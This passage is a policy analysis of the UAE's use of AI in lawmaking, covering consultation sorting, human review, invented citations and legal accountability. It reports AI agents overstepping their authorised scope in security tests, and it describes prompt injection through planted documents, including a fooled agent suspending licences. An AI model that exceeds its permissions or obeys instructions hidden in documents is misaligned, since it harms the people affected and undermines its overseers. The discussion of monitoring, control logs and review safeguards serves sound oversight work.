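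Consult was also poor at identifying reasons that were not on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they removed a label indicating that the person had given no reason. Some of these people had presumably given an unusual reason that the software missed. The reviewers later thought that a longer list of themes, which the software had produced and then condensed, would have covered most of these responses, so the problem should be fairly easy to fix.

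A larger test of Consult followed in a review of the water industry in England and Wales, which drew more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. On this measure, the tool sorts responses about as well as people do.

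A more widely quoted comparison is misleading. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. The comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to agree, while each group had only one. If Consult had agreed with each group 60 percent of the time, independently, it would have agreed with at least one of them 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

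The government credits Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat, and says experts spent 22 hours checking the tool's work, according to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). If that means 22 person-hours, it comes to 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample. Checking a sample is a sensible way to estimate the error rate, but it can easily miss a single response that points out a mistake in the penalty clause.

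### Outside influence on the system

Sorting the water responses cost £240, or about half a penny each. Writing a fake response with a language model probably costs about as little. Suppose 2,000 people comment on the 14-day limit, 1,200 in favour and 800 against. Someone who adds 600 fake responses against it turns the majority in favour into a minority of 1,200 to 1,400.

Officials can't rely on style to spot AI-written fakes. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared real answers from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, with AI imitations of the same speakers. People rated the imitations higher on all three qualities.

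Software can remove exact copies, but a language model can word each letter differently. The office could confirm that every respondent is a real resident. This would stop most mass-produced letters, but it would also discourage honest critics, especially in a country with a poor Freedom House rating on political rights, which Schneier on Security notes is the case here. It seems better to use consultations mainly to collect arguments, so that 600 letters making the same argument count as one. To find out how many people support the limit, the office can survey a random sample, which outsiders can't easily flood.

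Someone could also manipulate a system that reads foreign laws, reports and websites by publishing a text for it to find. The text might give a false account of another country's law or contain a hidden instruction to the model. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they read as the same kind of input, so they sometimes follow a command in a document they were only supposed to summarise.

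Influence of this kind can also be open. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites research that found that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. If a lobby gets the same clause into the laws of five small jurisdictions, an AI tool that compares laws may present it as common international practice.

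The office could accept only official gazettes and court registries as evidence of what the law is. It could also keep the software that reads outside documents separate from any software that can change records. For important recommendations, it could rerun the analysis with one source removed at a time. If removing a single document reverses the recommendation, an official should read that document. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because lobbying can also shape a genuine foreign law.

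### Agents connected to enforcement

If a planted document fools a system that only writes memos, the system writes a bad memo, which an official may reject. The UAE wants its system to use agentic AI and be connected to enforcement. If the same document fooled an agent with access to the licensing database, the agent could suspend hundreds of licences before anyone read its reasons.

Agents also choose their own intermediate steps, and may take ones that nobody authorised. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during what should have been an isolated security test. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

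Those agents were doing hacking exercises, so an agent that processes licences is much less likely to attack anyone. Still, the government shouldn't rely on written instructions to keep an agent within its limits. It could give the agent that looks for legal gaps read-only access to databases, and have the enforcement software accept new rules only from the officially published text. Waiting a few days before enforcing a new rule would also give staff time to notice mistakes.

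### Who gains power

The essay on Schneier on Security argues that AI in lawmaking mainly serves those who already hold power. In the UAE, it would give the hereditary rulers new tools to "express, enact, and enforce their preferred policies". The essay also warns that AI could make laws more complex by adding thousands of special cases, some of them loopholes that would benefit a favoured company without any reader noticing. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such loopholes "microlegislation".

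The first point fits the UAE, where the Cabinet's own staff run the system and the Federal National Council can't block a bill. But rulers who can already pass almost any law gain little formal power from AI. It mostly lets them revise more provisions in more detail with fewer experts. The concern about loopholes is plausible, although the essay gives no example of one that AI wrote. Critics can also use AI to search for loopholes, but they may not see the text of a decree-law until it is in force.

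Sanders and Schneier also argue that AI can help a legislature control the executive. A legislature that doesn't trust an agency writes detailed laws to limit its discretion, which takes staff. They cite a finding that major US laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches. The finding shows that legislators want detail, but not that AI has shifted any power to them.

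A small piece of evidence comes from San Francisco, where the sponsors of the ordinance on reports restored several of the reports after a supervisor used Claude to examine the ordinance. In the UAE, members of the Federal National Council could ask the system who benefits from each exception in a government bill. They would be better informed, but they would depend on a tool that the Cabinet's staff control.

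*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that states respond to people partly because they need them, for example as taxpayers, workers and officials, so a state that can rely on AI instead may respond to them less. The UAE may be an early test because, according to Al Bayan, its government wants to shift 50 percent of its work to agentic AI within two years.

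This argument is hard to test because states that depend less on their people also differ in many other ways. The UAE has no personal income tax, but it competes for foreign workers and investors, who can leave if its rules become too unpleasant. It would have less reason to avoid such rules if AI replaced many of those workers.

A harsh rule normally needs staff to apply it, and they can object, delay or make exceptions. Automatic enforcement removes the need for their cooperation. This takes away a protection for residents if the staff were humane, but it helps residents if the staff were corrupt or played favourites. Researchers could check whether the government's responsiveness changes by comparing how often it revises drafts following public objections before and after introducing the system.

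The UAE government responds to such concerns by saying that people remain in charge. "Responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human," Al Hammadi said in Davos, according to the UAE Cabinet's website. In her November speech, she also said that lawmaking should start from fixed principles and that a law's success should depend on its effect on people's quality of life.

This is formally right, since a person approves every law. But the goal of "quality of life" doesn't determine how a system should weigh a tenant's wait against a landlord's inspection, and the government has not said who chooses the indicators, the foreign models and the weights. If the Cabinet set them, its claim would be largely justified, and the system might be easier to steer than a ministry where each official applies personal preferences. If a contractor's engineers set them, a minister could still reject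 the 14-day limit, but might never learn that a slightly lower w would have produced a recommendation of seven days.

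## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The UAE's main safeguard is human review, so its value depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. A minister can't object to a hidden weight, or to the forgotten fine in Article 41, unless someone notices it first.

### What the UAE has promised

Under the Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop framework, people are to decide "at every critical point from data to decision", according to UAE Legislation. The framework is also meant to keep the system's outputs consistent with the constitution and the rest of the law.

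"From data to decision" implies more human review than a signature at the end. Before the minister sees a recommendation on the 14-day limit, one official might check that the database links the right rulings to Article 14, another might check the reading of the article, and a third might check the forecast. Early checks are valuable because a wrong link corrected at the start can't distort the forecast. But the government's summary doesn't define the critical points, so there could be a dozen or just two (the decisions to draft an amendment and to adopt it).

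Al Hammadi, the minister in charge, said in Davos in January 2026 that there is a mechanism to stop the model if it gives biased or harmful results, and that all its outputs must be traceable to a legal basis, not only to statistical patterns. The model can also report that people aren't complying with a law, but it will not impose penalties (Khaleej Times, *الإمارات تُحدّث 90% من تشريعاتها في 4 سنوات*).

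That last limit seems narrower than the May 2025 plan, in which the system would enforce laws immediately through government databases, but the difference may be small in practice. A shop owner who cannot renew a licence through the database has to close, whether or not this legally counts as a penalty.

The stop mechanism would be useful in an emergency, but someone has to recognise the bias before using it. Stopping the model also doesn't repeal the amendments the government has already adopted on its advice.

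A log of the system's actions would help people trace such amendments. In October 2026, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described an "agent control tower" to which every AI agent in the federal government must connect. It logs every action and "thought" of each agent, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). People and other agents audit the agents, he said in WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). He was speaking about government agents in general, but the rule would presumably cover the lawmaking system, which uses agentic AI. To show whether review works, the log would also have to record what officials did, such as whether they opened the cited rulings before approving a recommendation.

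Al Olama also ruled out letting AI agents make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. Most laws on business, work or housing affect many people's livelihoods, but the lawmaking system complies with this rule because it only recommends changes. If officials approved whatever it recommended, though, the system would in effect be deciding. The UAE can therefore keep to its own rule only if officials actually scrutinize the recommendations.

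Lawyers have described more safeguards than these, but partly as inferences or advice. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons inferred several from the white paper, including a kill switch, an audit trail and authorities tied to particular roles. Al Hammadi's remarks make the kill switch an official claim, and the control tower is a kind of audit trail, though for agents in general. The role-based authorities are still only an inference. BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) recommends a robust record of approvals, regular audits with independent oversight, and a written rule that human review is compulsory at each stage. These are sensible recommendations, but they don't describe what the government has built.

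It is also unclear whether human control is meant to be permanent. According to the UAE Cabinet's website, Al Hammadi said that authority must "always" remain human. But Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that her view "at this stage" is that a human is in command. People speak loosely on panels, so the difference may mean nothing. But it would matter a lot if the government later decided that routine amendments no longer needed human approval.

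### Why reviewers miss things

The UAE is not alone in relying on human review. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, and that the assumption behind it deserves much closer scrutiny.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and criticized them for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to the paper's 2021 draft, the evidence suggests that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require. If so, promising human review can do harm, because a government may adopt a system that it would otherwise have considered too unreliable.

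Green writes about government algorithms in general, and the people who oversee them often judge individual cases. A lawyer reviewing an amendment should have some advantages over an official who has to accept or reject a risk score, because the lawyer can read the same law as the system and usually has time to ask a colleague. So Green's conclusion is a strong reason to test the legal reviewers, but it doesn't establish how well they would do.

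The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the example with 670 flagged provisions, the tool missed 20 faulty ones. Even careful reviewers won't see those 20 if they check only the flagged provisions.

Diligent reviewers can miss errors too. Suppose the recommendation to shorten the deposit period arrives with a quotation from Article 14, a summary of the rulings and a chart of complaints. The reviewer compares the quotation with the official text, finds it correct, and reasonably becomes more confident in the rest. But the file omits Article 41, which contains the fine, so the reviewer misses the mistake even after checking everything in the file.

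Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when a system has a good track record. A lawyer who has checked 50 recommendations and found nothing wrong will probably spend less time on the 51st, which is arguably reasonable. Even with less careful review, a more reliable system would usually lead to fewer bad laws, but the improvement would be smaller than its designers would expect if they assumed that reviewers stayed equally alert.

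Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. An official may do so because they distrust the system or wrote the provision that would be changed. Forcing reviewers to reject more recommendations would stop more of the wrong ones, but also more of the correct ones.

Reviewers will probably be better at catching a wrong article number than a questionable trade-off between tenants and landlords. In the experiments described earlier, warnings about the AI generally helped people sorting items, but not people writing with a slanted assistant.

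People can also do much better with AI than without it, as they did when they used Stanford's search tool to find federal crimes and San Francisco's reporting duties in legal text. The San Francisco lawyers' task suited human review because they could compare the text of each result with a simple definition. A reviewer can't check a forecast of how landlords will react to a shorter limit this way, and it may take years to find out whether the forecast was right.

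### Invented references in government documents

Governments have published documents with errors that someone could have found by searching for a title online. In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy that it had released for public comment. At least six of the draft's 67 academic references didn't exist. The news site News24 flagged them, and the journals' editors confirmed that the articles were fake, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*.

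In a statement posted on 26 April, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation for the faulty references in the country's AI policy was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them (Maruccia, *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*). Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he admitted his department had failed to spot the references before releasing the policy.

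Lack of time is a poor excuse here. At five minutes per reference, one person could have looked up all 67 in less than six hours. Even a random sample of 20 would have had an 89 percent chance of including at least one of the six. Perhaps everyone who handled the draft assumed someone else had checked.

iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes similar cases elsewhere:

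| Document | Errors | Who raised them |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 references invented | News24 and the civil rights group Article One |
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department (2025) | Faulty citations; academics also alleged invented quotations | Academics and the *Australian Financial Review* |
| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Invented citations in a 526-page report | *The Independent* |
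| A threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | Researchers at a German public institution, cited by *Der Spiegel* |
| The Trump administration's report on children's health (2025) | Nonexistent studies and mixed-up authors | *The Washington Post* found a marker that often indicates ChatGPT |

Deloitte confirmed to the Australian finance department that its AI tools had produced errors, including some in footnotes and references. ENISA admitted the same problem. The White House called the errors in the health report "formatting issues" and published a revised version within hours.

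In all five cases, outsiders pointed out the errors after the authors had finished. But these cases can't show how often internal reviewers fail, because the public mostly sees the errors that reviewers missed. If an official deletes an invented source before publication, no newspaper reports it. Reviewers could have caught every error in thousands of other documents. The cases do show that an official document can pass through a department or a large consultancy without anyone opening all of its sources.

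These are also the easiest errors to find. The same outsiders may have missed places where these documents cite a real source that doesn't support the claim.

Academic publishing has the same problem despite peer review. ABP Live cites an analysis in *Nature* that found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in more than 2.5 percent of papers published in 2025, up from 0.3 percent in 2024. Peer reviewers are subject experts, but they mostly judge the argument and methods and may never look up the references.

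A government can easily replace a bad footnote without learning anything from it. Maruccia expects South Africa to keep most of the policy's other provisions in the revised draft. Those provisions may be good, but if removing a source doesn't change a conclusion, the source probably wasn't the reason for it. A reviewer could ask which claim each source supports and whether the recommendation would change without it. This takes longer than checking that the source exists, but it also catches real sources that the recommendation doesn't depend on.

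The mistakes may also cluster where they do the most harm. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports a US federal judge's finding that the health department had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. According to Crosscheck, these citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. A language model that has to support a claim will similarly tend to produce something that looks like a source even if there isn't one. Reviewers should therefore start with the claims that a recommendation can't do without.

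A second review doesn't help much if the same people repeat the same method. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who were caught citing fake cases in a court filing and whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

The UAE's software should be able to reject most invented legal citations automatically, which leaves reviewers more time for the harder errors. But the journalists and academics who caught the invented references could do so because they had access to the documents. Outsiders won't see a recommendation that stays inside the Cabinet's offices, so the official reviewers would also have to do the checking that outsiders did.

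### The hours that review takes

In the earlier example, a tool flagged 670 provisions, of which 180 really needed to change and 490 were fine as they were. If a lawyer spends four hours on each flag, the review takes

670 × 4 = 2,680 hours

or 67 weeks of 40 hours for one person. Four hours isn't generous. The lawyer might need half an hour for the provision and its earlier versions, an hour and a half for the rulings, an hour to look for other provisions that depend on it, 45 minutes for the evidence on effects, and 15 minutes to write down the decision.

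Suppose that the reviewers catch 90 percent of the 490 wrong flags and approve all 180 correct ones. They then approve 229 flags, of which 49, or 21 percent, are wrong.

| Wrong flags that reviewers pass | Faulty recommendations approved | Good recommendations approved | Share of approvals that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| 10% | 49 | 180 | 21% |
| 30% | 147 | 180 | 45% |
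| 50% | 245 | 180 | 58% |

To reduce the share of faulty approvals to 5 percent, reviewers would have to catch about 98 percent of the wrong flags, and few people are that accurate at a repetitive task.

Whether repairing 180 provisions is worth damaging 49 depends on how much harm each mistake does. Without the tool, the 180 faulty provisions might have gone unnoticed. If damaging a sound provision does as much harm as repairing a faulty one does good, the government comes out well ahead. It breaks even if the harm is, on average, about 3.7 times as large as the benefit (180 ÷ 49). The harm could easily be that large if most of the repairs update outdated agency names and some of the damaged provisions are safety rules.

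If review time had to fall by 70 percent, the reduction the UAE gives for lawmaking as a whole, the office would have 804 hours for review instead of 2,680.

It could cut the time spent on each flag from four hours to 72 minutes. That is enough to read the provision, the system's summary of the rulings and the proposed text, but not the rulings themselves. Yet some of the worst errors in the tests of legal research tools were summaries that reported the opposite of what a court had decided. If reviewers with less time approved 30 percent of the wrong flags instead of 10 percent, almost half of the approved recommendations would be faulty.

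It could also hire more lawyers. With 3.3 times as many, the review would take 30 percent of the time, and the lawyers could still spend four hours on each flag. The work wouldn't be any cheaper, and the new lawyers would need to know the UAE's law well, but this is the only option that speeds up review without relying more on the software or having reviewers check less thoroughly.

Finally, the system could raise fewer flags. At four hours per flag, 804 hours is enough for 201 flags. If these still included all 180 correct ones, only 21 could be wrong, down from 490.

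A second AI model could do part of this by checking the flags before people see them. Suppose it discards 80 percent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5 percent of the correct ones. That leaves 98 wrong and 171 correct flags, which take 1,076 hours to review, 60 percent less than before. If the reviewers again pass 10 percent of the wrong ones, only about 10 faulty recommendations go forward. The time saved and the errors avoided would be well worth the loss of nine good recommendations.

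Neither model caught the 98 remaining errors. These are probably also the hardest for people to catch, so the reviewers may well pass more than 10 percent of them. The second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when both were trained on similar data. The office should measure how many wrong flags get past both checks before it reduces the number of lawyers.

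### Reading the law before the recommendation

A reviewer who starts with the system's conclusion will tend to look for reasons to agree with it. The office could give the reviewer the provision, the rulings and the question, and ask for a short written answer before showing what the system recommends. For Article 14, the reviewer would note what the article requires, which other provisions depend on it, and whether it needs to change. If the reviewer's answer differs from the system's, a colleague would look at both.

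The writing experiments suggest why it matters that reviewers answer before seeing the system's recommendation. Slanted suggestions shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of them. Writing the answer down also records what the reviewer thought beforehand, which makes it harder to adopt the system's view without noticing. But people can defend their first answer too stubbornly and reject good recommendations.

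This method makes the reviewer independent only if the system doesn't choose all the reading material. If the system supplies the file and leaves out Article 41, the reviewer will probably miss the fine as well. The reviewer should therefore search the legislation at least once without help, so this kind of review will rarely fit into 72 minutes.

The office can test the method on its normal work by splitting the 670 flags at random into two halves. Reviewers would read the law first for one half and see the recommendation first for the other. Suppose they approve 30 percent of the first half and 45 percent of the second. With 335 flags in each half, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so seeing the recommendation first would have raised approvals by about 15 percentage points. Some of this increase could be justified, because the system may point out real faults that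 reviewers would otherwise miss. To find out, the office would need to know which approvals were wrong.

### A second reviewer who argues against

The office could give every approved recommendation to a second person, who would look for the best reason to reject it. This takes less time than reviewing everything twice, because the second person reads only what the first approved. In the example, checking the 229 approved recommendations adds 916 hours, about a third of the time the original review took.

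If the second reviewer also caught 90 percent of the errors, independently of the first, only about five of the 49 faulty recommendations would remain. But the second reviewer would miss many of the same errors as the first, because an error that is hard for one lawyer to see is usually hard for another. If the second reviewer caught only half of the 49, about 25 would remain, which would still make the 916 hours worthwhile.

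Telling a reviewer to look for faults seems to matter, at least when the reviewer is a language model, as the experiment with contradictory tax cases showed. People may respond similarly, but a test of language models is weak evidence for that.

Colleagues may start to ignore a reviewer who has to object to everything, because they learn that the objections are part of the job. It would be better if the second reviewer sometimes had a real reason to disagree. For the deposit limit, the office could send the recommendation to officials in the emirate that still gives landlords 30 days. They know why they chose that period and would readily point out that the recommendation overlooks furnished flats. They might also defend a bad rule because it is theirs, so they should be able to object to the change but not block it.

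AI agents could argue the other side at a much lower cost than a second person, and Al Olama's description of agents that audit agents suggests a similar approach. They don't get tired, and they can look up every cross-reference. But language models from different families tend to give similar answers, so an AI auditor works best alongside the second person.

### Planting errors

Without a test, the office doesn't know whether its reviewers approve 2 percent of the wrong flags or 30 percent. It can find out by adding recommendations that contain deliberate errors to the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they reject. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags and records whether the screeners notice them.

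Suppose the office plants 30 errors and the reviewers catch 27. The measured rate is 90 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. Each planted error takes four hours to review, so 30 add 120 hours and 100 add 400. The more precise estimate therefore increases the workload by 15 percent. The office could spread the planted errors over a year.

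The result depends on which errors the office plants. Reviewers will catch article numbers that don't exist, so a test with only those errors will give a misleadingly high score. A useful test would also include a ruling linked to the wrong version of a law, a summary that reverses the court's decision, an amendment that omits the penalty clause, and a recommendation that sets when the 14 days begin with no note that this is a choice. The office should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, because a reviewer who catches every bad citation but no missing clauses would still have a fairly good average.

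A test of whether reviewers catch planted errors should also include some sound recommendations, chosen because experienced lawyers agree they are right. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them after each decision so that none is enacted. The list has to be kept separate from the system, and the enforcement databases should have no access to the test cases.

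### Limiting the number of recommendations

A system that suggests updates on its own schedule can easily produce more of them than people can read. The office can work out the limit in advance:

recommendations per week = reviewers × hours per week ÷ hours per recommendation

Three lawyers who each have 20 hours a week for this work can together review 15 recommendations a week, so the 670 flags would take them about 45 weeks. If the system adds 30 more every week, the backlog will grow by 15 a week, and the lawyers will be under constant pressure to spend less time on each one.

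The office should therefore send reviewers only as many recommendations as they have time to examine, and let the rest wait. Reviewers should take the most harmful faults first, but also check a random sample of the waiting recommendations in case the system has ranked them badly. A recommendation that nobody reviews should expire and leave the law as it is.

The size of each package matters as well as the number of recommendations. The sponsors of San Francisco's 362-page ordinance restored several reports only after the board postponed the vote. A minister who gets 200 amendments in one bill is in a similar position to the board, even if a lawyer has carefully reviewed each one.

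### Stricter review for criminal law and basic rights

Four hours of review may be more than a correction to a ministry's name needs, and far too little for a new criminal offence. The UAE already sorts its government services by risk. Al Olama said that about 70 percent of them could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30 percent, the risk of an error is higher than the government accepts, so it isn't considering automating them. He gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task.

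The office could do the same with provisions. One lawyer could approve a corrected cross-reference. A change to a fee or a deadline, such as the 14-day limit, would need one reviewer who reads the law first and a second who argues against the change. For crimes, detention, citizenship or family law, the system might only point out possible faults, and people would work out the remedy and write the text. This would be slower, but a later correction can't give back the time someone has spent in prison under a badly drafted provision.

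The subject of a law is only a rough guide to the risk of amending it. Article 41 of the tenancy law imposes a fine, even though tenancy sounds like a harmless subject, and the definition of "deposit" determines who has to pay it. A change to that definition would look minor but could immediately make hundreds of landlords liable. The office should sort amendments by what they can do to a person. A lawyer should do the sorting, because a system that labels its own recommendations as low-risk would also determine how closely people check them.

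## Accountability and disclosure

Some mistakes will get past even careful reviewers. Suppose the lawmaking system makes the error described earlier, linking old rulings to the new 14-day text, and therefore recommends doubling the fine for late repayment. Nobody notices the wrong links, the government enacts the change, and landlords who repay late start paying double because of a problem that never existed.

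### Who answers for a faulty law

At least five parties contributed to the doubled fine:

| Party | What it controlled | Who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and the linking software | The government, under the contract |
| Regulatory Intelligence Office | The data, the settings and the checks | The Secretary-General of the Cabinet |
| Drafter | The wording | The drafter's superiors |
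| Minister | Whether to propose the change | The Cabinet, and the Federal National Council through questions |
| Bodies that enact the law | Whether the text became law | Courts, if the law breaches the constitution |

None of these routes starts with the landlord who paid the fine, and each party can blame another. The vendor only supplied a suggestion, the office had lawyers check it, the drafter followed instructions, the minister relied on expert advice, and the Federal National Council saw an ordinary government bill. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". It is much older than AI, but AI makes it worse because nobody can discipline or sue the software.

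The landlord could try to sue the vendor. According to Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025), the UAE's civil code made people liable for harm they caused by negligence, which could include negligent design or oversight of an AI system. The new Civil Transactions Law has since replaced that code. The landlord would still have to show that the software caused his loss, even though several people approved the change after the software recommended it.

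Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen leading arbitral institutions warned the European Commission in July 2026 that its draft guidelines on AI could impose duties on the wrong parties and obscure who is accountable. The dispute is partly over whether the rules should apply to the institution that administers a case or the tribunal that decides it. The Regulatory Intelligence Office is comparable to the institution and the minister to the tribunal. It would be sensible for the head of the office to answer for the accuracy of a recommendation and the minister for the decision to act on it.

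The Cabinet AI Advisor, a newer system, makes this division harder to maintain. It consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse legislation and policies, assess their impact and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). A minister may therefore get one AI system's advice on a law that another AI system proposed. It is unclear how the two are connected. If they share a database, they may rely on the same wrong links, and the minister could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

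### Reconstructing the reasons

Even if the minister resigned over the doubled fine, the government might not learn why the recommendation was wrong. It needs to find out because, if wrong links were the cause, they may also have affected 30 other recommendations. Investigators can't find those recommendations if they can't tell whether the error came from a link, a misreading or a bad forecast.

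Asking the system afterwards why it made a recommendation is unreliable. The vendor may have replaced the model, and staff may have corrected the database. Even the same model would write a new explanation, which might sound convincing without matching what produced the recommendation. The logs that the UAE's control tower collects from government agents are better evidence because the software records them at the time. But a model's written "thoughts" can also leave out something that influenced its answer.

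Investigators can learn more by changing one thing and running the system again. Suppose the system recommends a higher fine in 18 of 20 runs with the original file, but in only two of 20 after investigators correct the links. The wrong links were then very probably the main cause. This test requires the original documents, the instructions and the exact version of the model, so the government should require the vendor by contract to keep old versions available.

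The test explains the recommendation but not why the minister accepted it. The minister may have cared little about the rulings and wanted higher fines anyway. Only the minister can explain the decision, preferably in a few sentences written at the time.

### What courts do with text a machine proposed

Judges also look for reasons when a law is ambiguous. If Article 14 doesn't specify whether the 14 days start when the tenant hands over the keys or when the contract ends, a court may ask what the legislature intended. But if a model wrote the article and nobody in government thought about the starting date, there is no intention on this point for the court to discover.

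Courts already face a version of this problem, because most legislators don't write the laws they vote on, and a large assembly rarely has one shared view of every clause. English courts therefore treat Parliament's intention as the meaning they can reasonably attribute to its words, as Lord Nicholls explained in the *Spath Holme* case. American textualist judges also focus on what the words would mean to a reasonable reader. Under either approach, it matters little whether a civil servant, a lobbyist or a language model proposed the text.

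Disclosure matters more when courts use background documents. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), English courts can consult a minister's clear statement to Parliament if the law is ambiguous. Suppose a model wrote that statement from the finished bill and guessed the date the law would take effect. The statement is still good evidence of what Parliament thought it was adopting if the minister read it out and members relied on it when they voted.

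The system's logs are much weaker evidence of what the law means. With thousands of pages of output, both sides in a dispute could usually find something helpful. The landlord's lawyer might find an output that counts the period from the end of the contract, and the tenant's lawyer another that counts it from the handover of the keys. A court would do better to ignore these outputs and look only at what officials decided, for example in a written instruction that the period should start when the keys are handed over.

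AI drafting can also undermine the courts' presumption that different words, such as "deposit" and "security sum", mean different things, because a model may vary its words for no reason. A judge who knew that AI had drafted a law could relax the presumption and would probably reach a better result in that case, but people would then have to know how a law was written to know what it means. It seems better for courts to read AI-drafted laws like any others and for the government to check for inconsistent terms before enactment.

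### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8 has two parts. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, and AI that out-of-court dispute resolution bodies use in a similar way. Point 8(b) covers AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them.

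Neither point 8(a) nor point 8(b) appears to cover legislative drafting. A ministry that drafts a law is not a judicial authority, and it is writing a general rule rather than deciding a particular case. The examples for point 8(a) in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* all concern the work of courts. The closest example to lawmaking, under point 8(b), is software that monitors which legislative proposals elected officials submit, and the Commission places it outside the high-risk category.

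Under the Act, software that suggests to a judge how Article 14 applies to a tenant's suit for her deposit is high-risk, but software that suggests what Article 14 should require of every landlord is not. Recital 61, which explains point 8, cites AI's possible effects on democracy and the rule of law as reasons to regulate it in courts. The distinction is odd because lawmaking can affect both at least as much. It could be defended on the grounds that a bill goes through a public debate and a vote before it binds anyone. That is a fair defense in a country with a strong parliament, but a weaker one for a decree that takes effect without debate.

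A larger system could still become high-risk, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) consider how a system's parts work together rather than judging each separately. If an EU government connected its lawmaking database to a tool that suggests decisions to judges, the combined system could qualify. Automatic enforcement might not qualify under the law enforcement category, because the draft excludes administrative offences and non-punitive compliance checks from it.

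These guidelines are only a draft, and the European Commission does not treat its examples as exhaustive. Even the final version won't bind the courts. Addleshaw Goddard point out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act lets the Commission add uses to the areas in Annex III, so the Commission could add lawmaking without a new act.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. After the EU amended the Act in 2026, the rules will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Systems in use before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The deadline for public authorities is less clear, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft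 Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives it as 2 August 2030.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest have had to label them, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But the Act exempts texts that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry's explanatory note on Article 14 would probably need no label if an official had checked and signed it.

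None of this applies to the UAE's own laws. But Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) explains that the labelling rules apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Presight might therefore have to follow the Act if it sold a version of the system to a European ministry.

### American, British and parliamentary rules

American agencies' duty to give reasons for regulations comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and explains the final rule. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags because the agency had not explained it adequately. In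 2019, the Court also rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was not the real reason.

These rulings make it risky for officials to choose a rule and then have a model invent the justification, because the reasons may sound good but conflict with the agency's own documents. But the duty to give reasons doesn't in itself require an agency to disclose that a model wrote them. It also doesn't bind Congress, which can pass a statute without explaining it.

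In 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using algorithmic tools to find outdated, redundant or incorrect rules. It also recommended that they disclose whether and how they used such tools in a review. This advice covers DOGE's deregulation tools, but it is not binding. Much of what the public knows about those tools comes from documents that journalists obtained.

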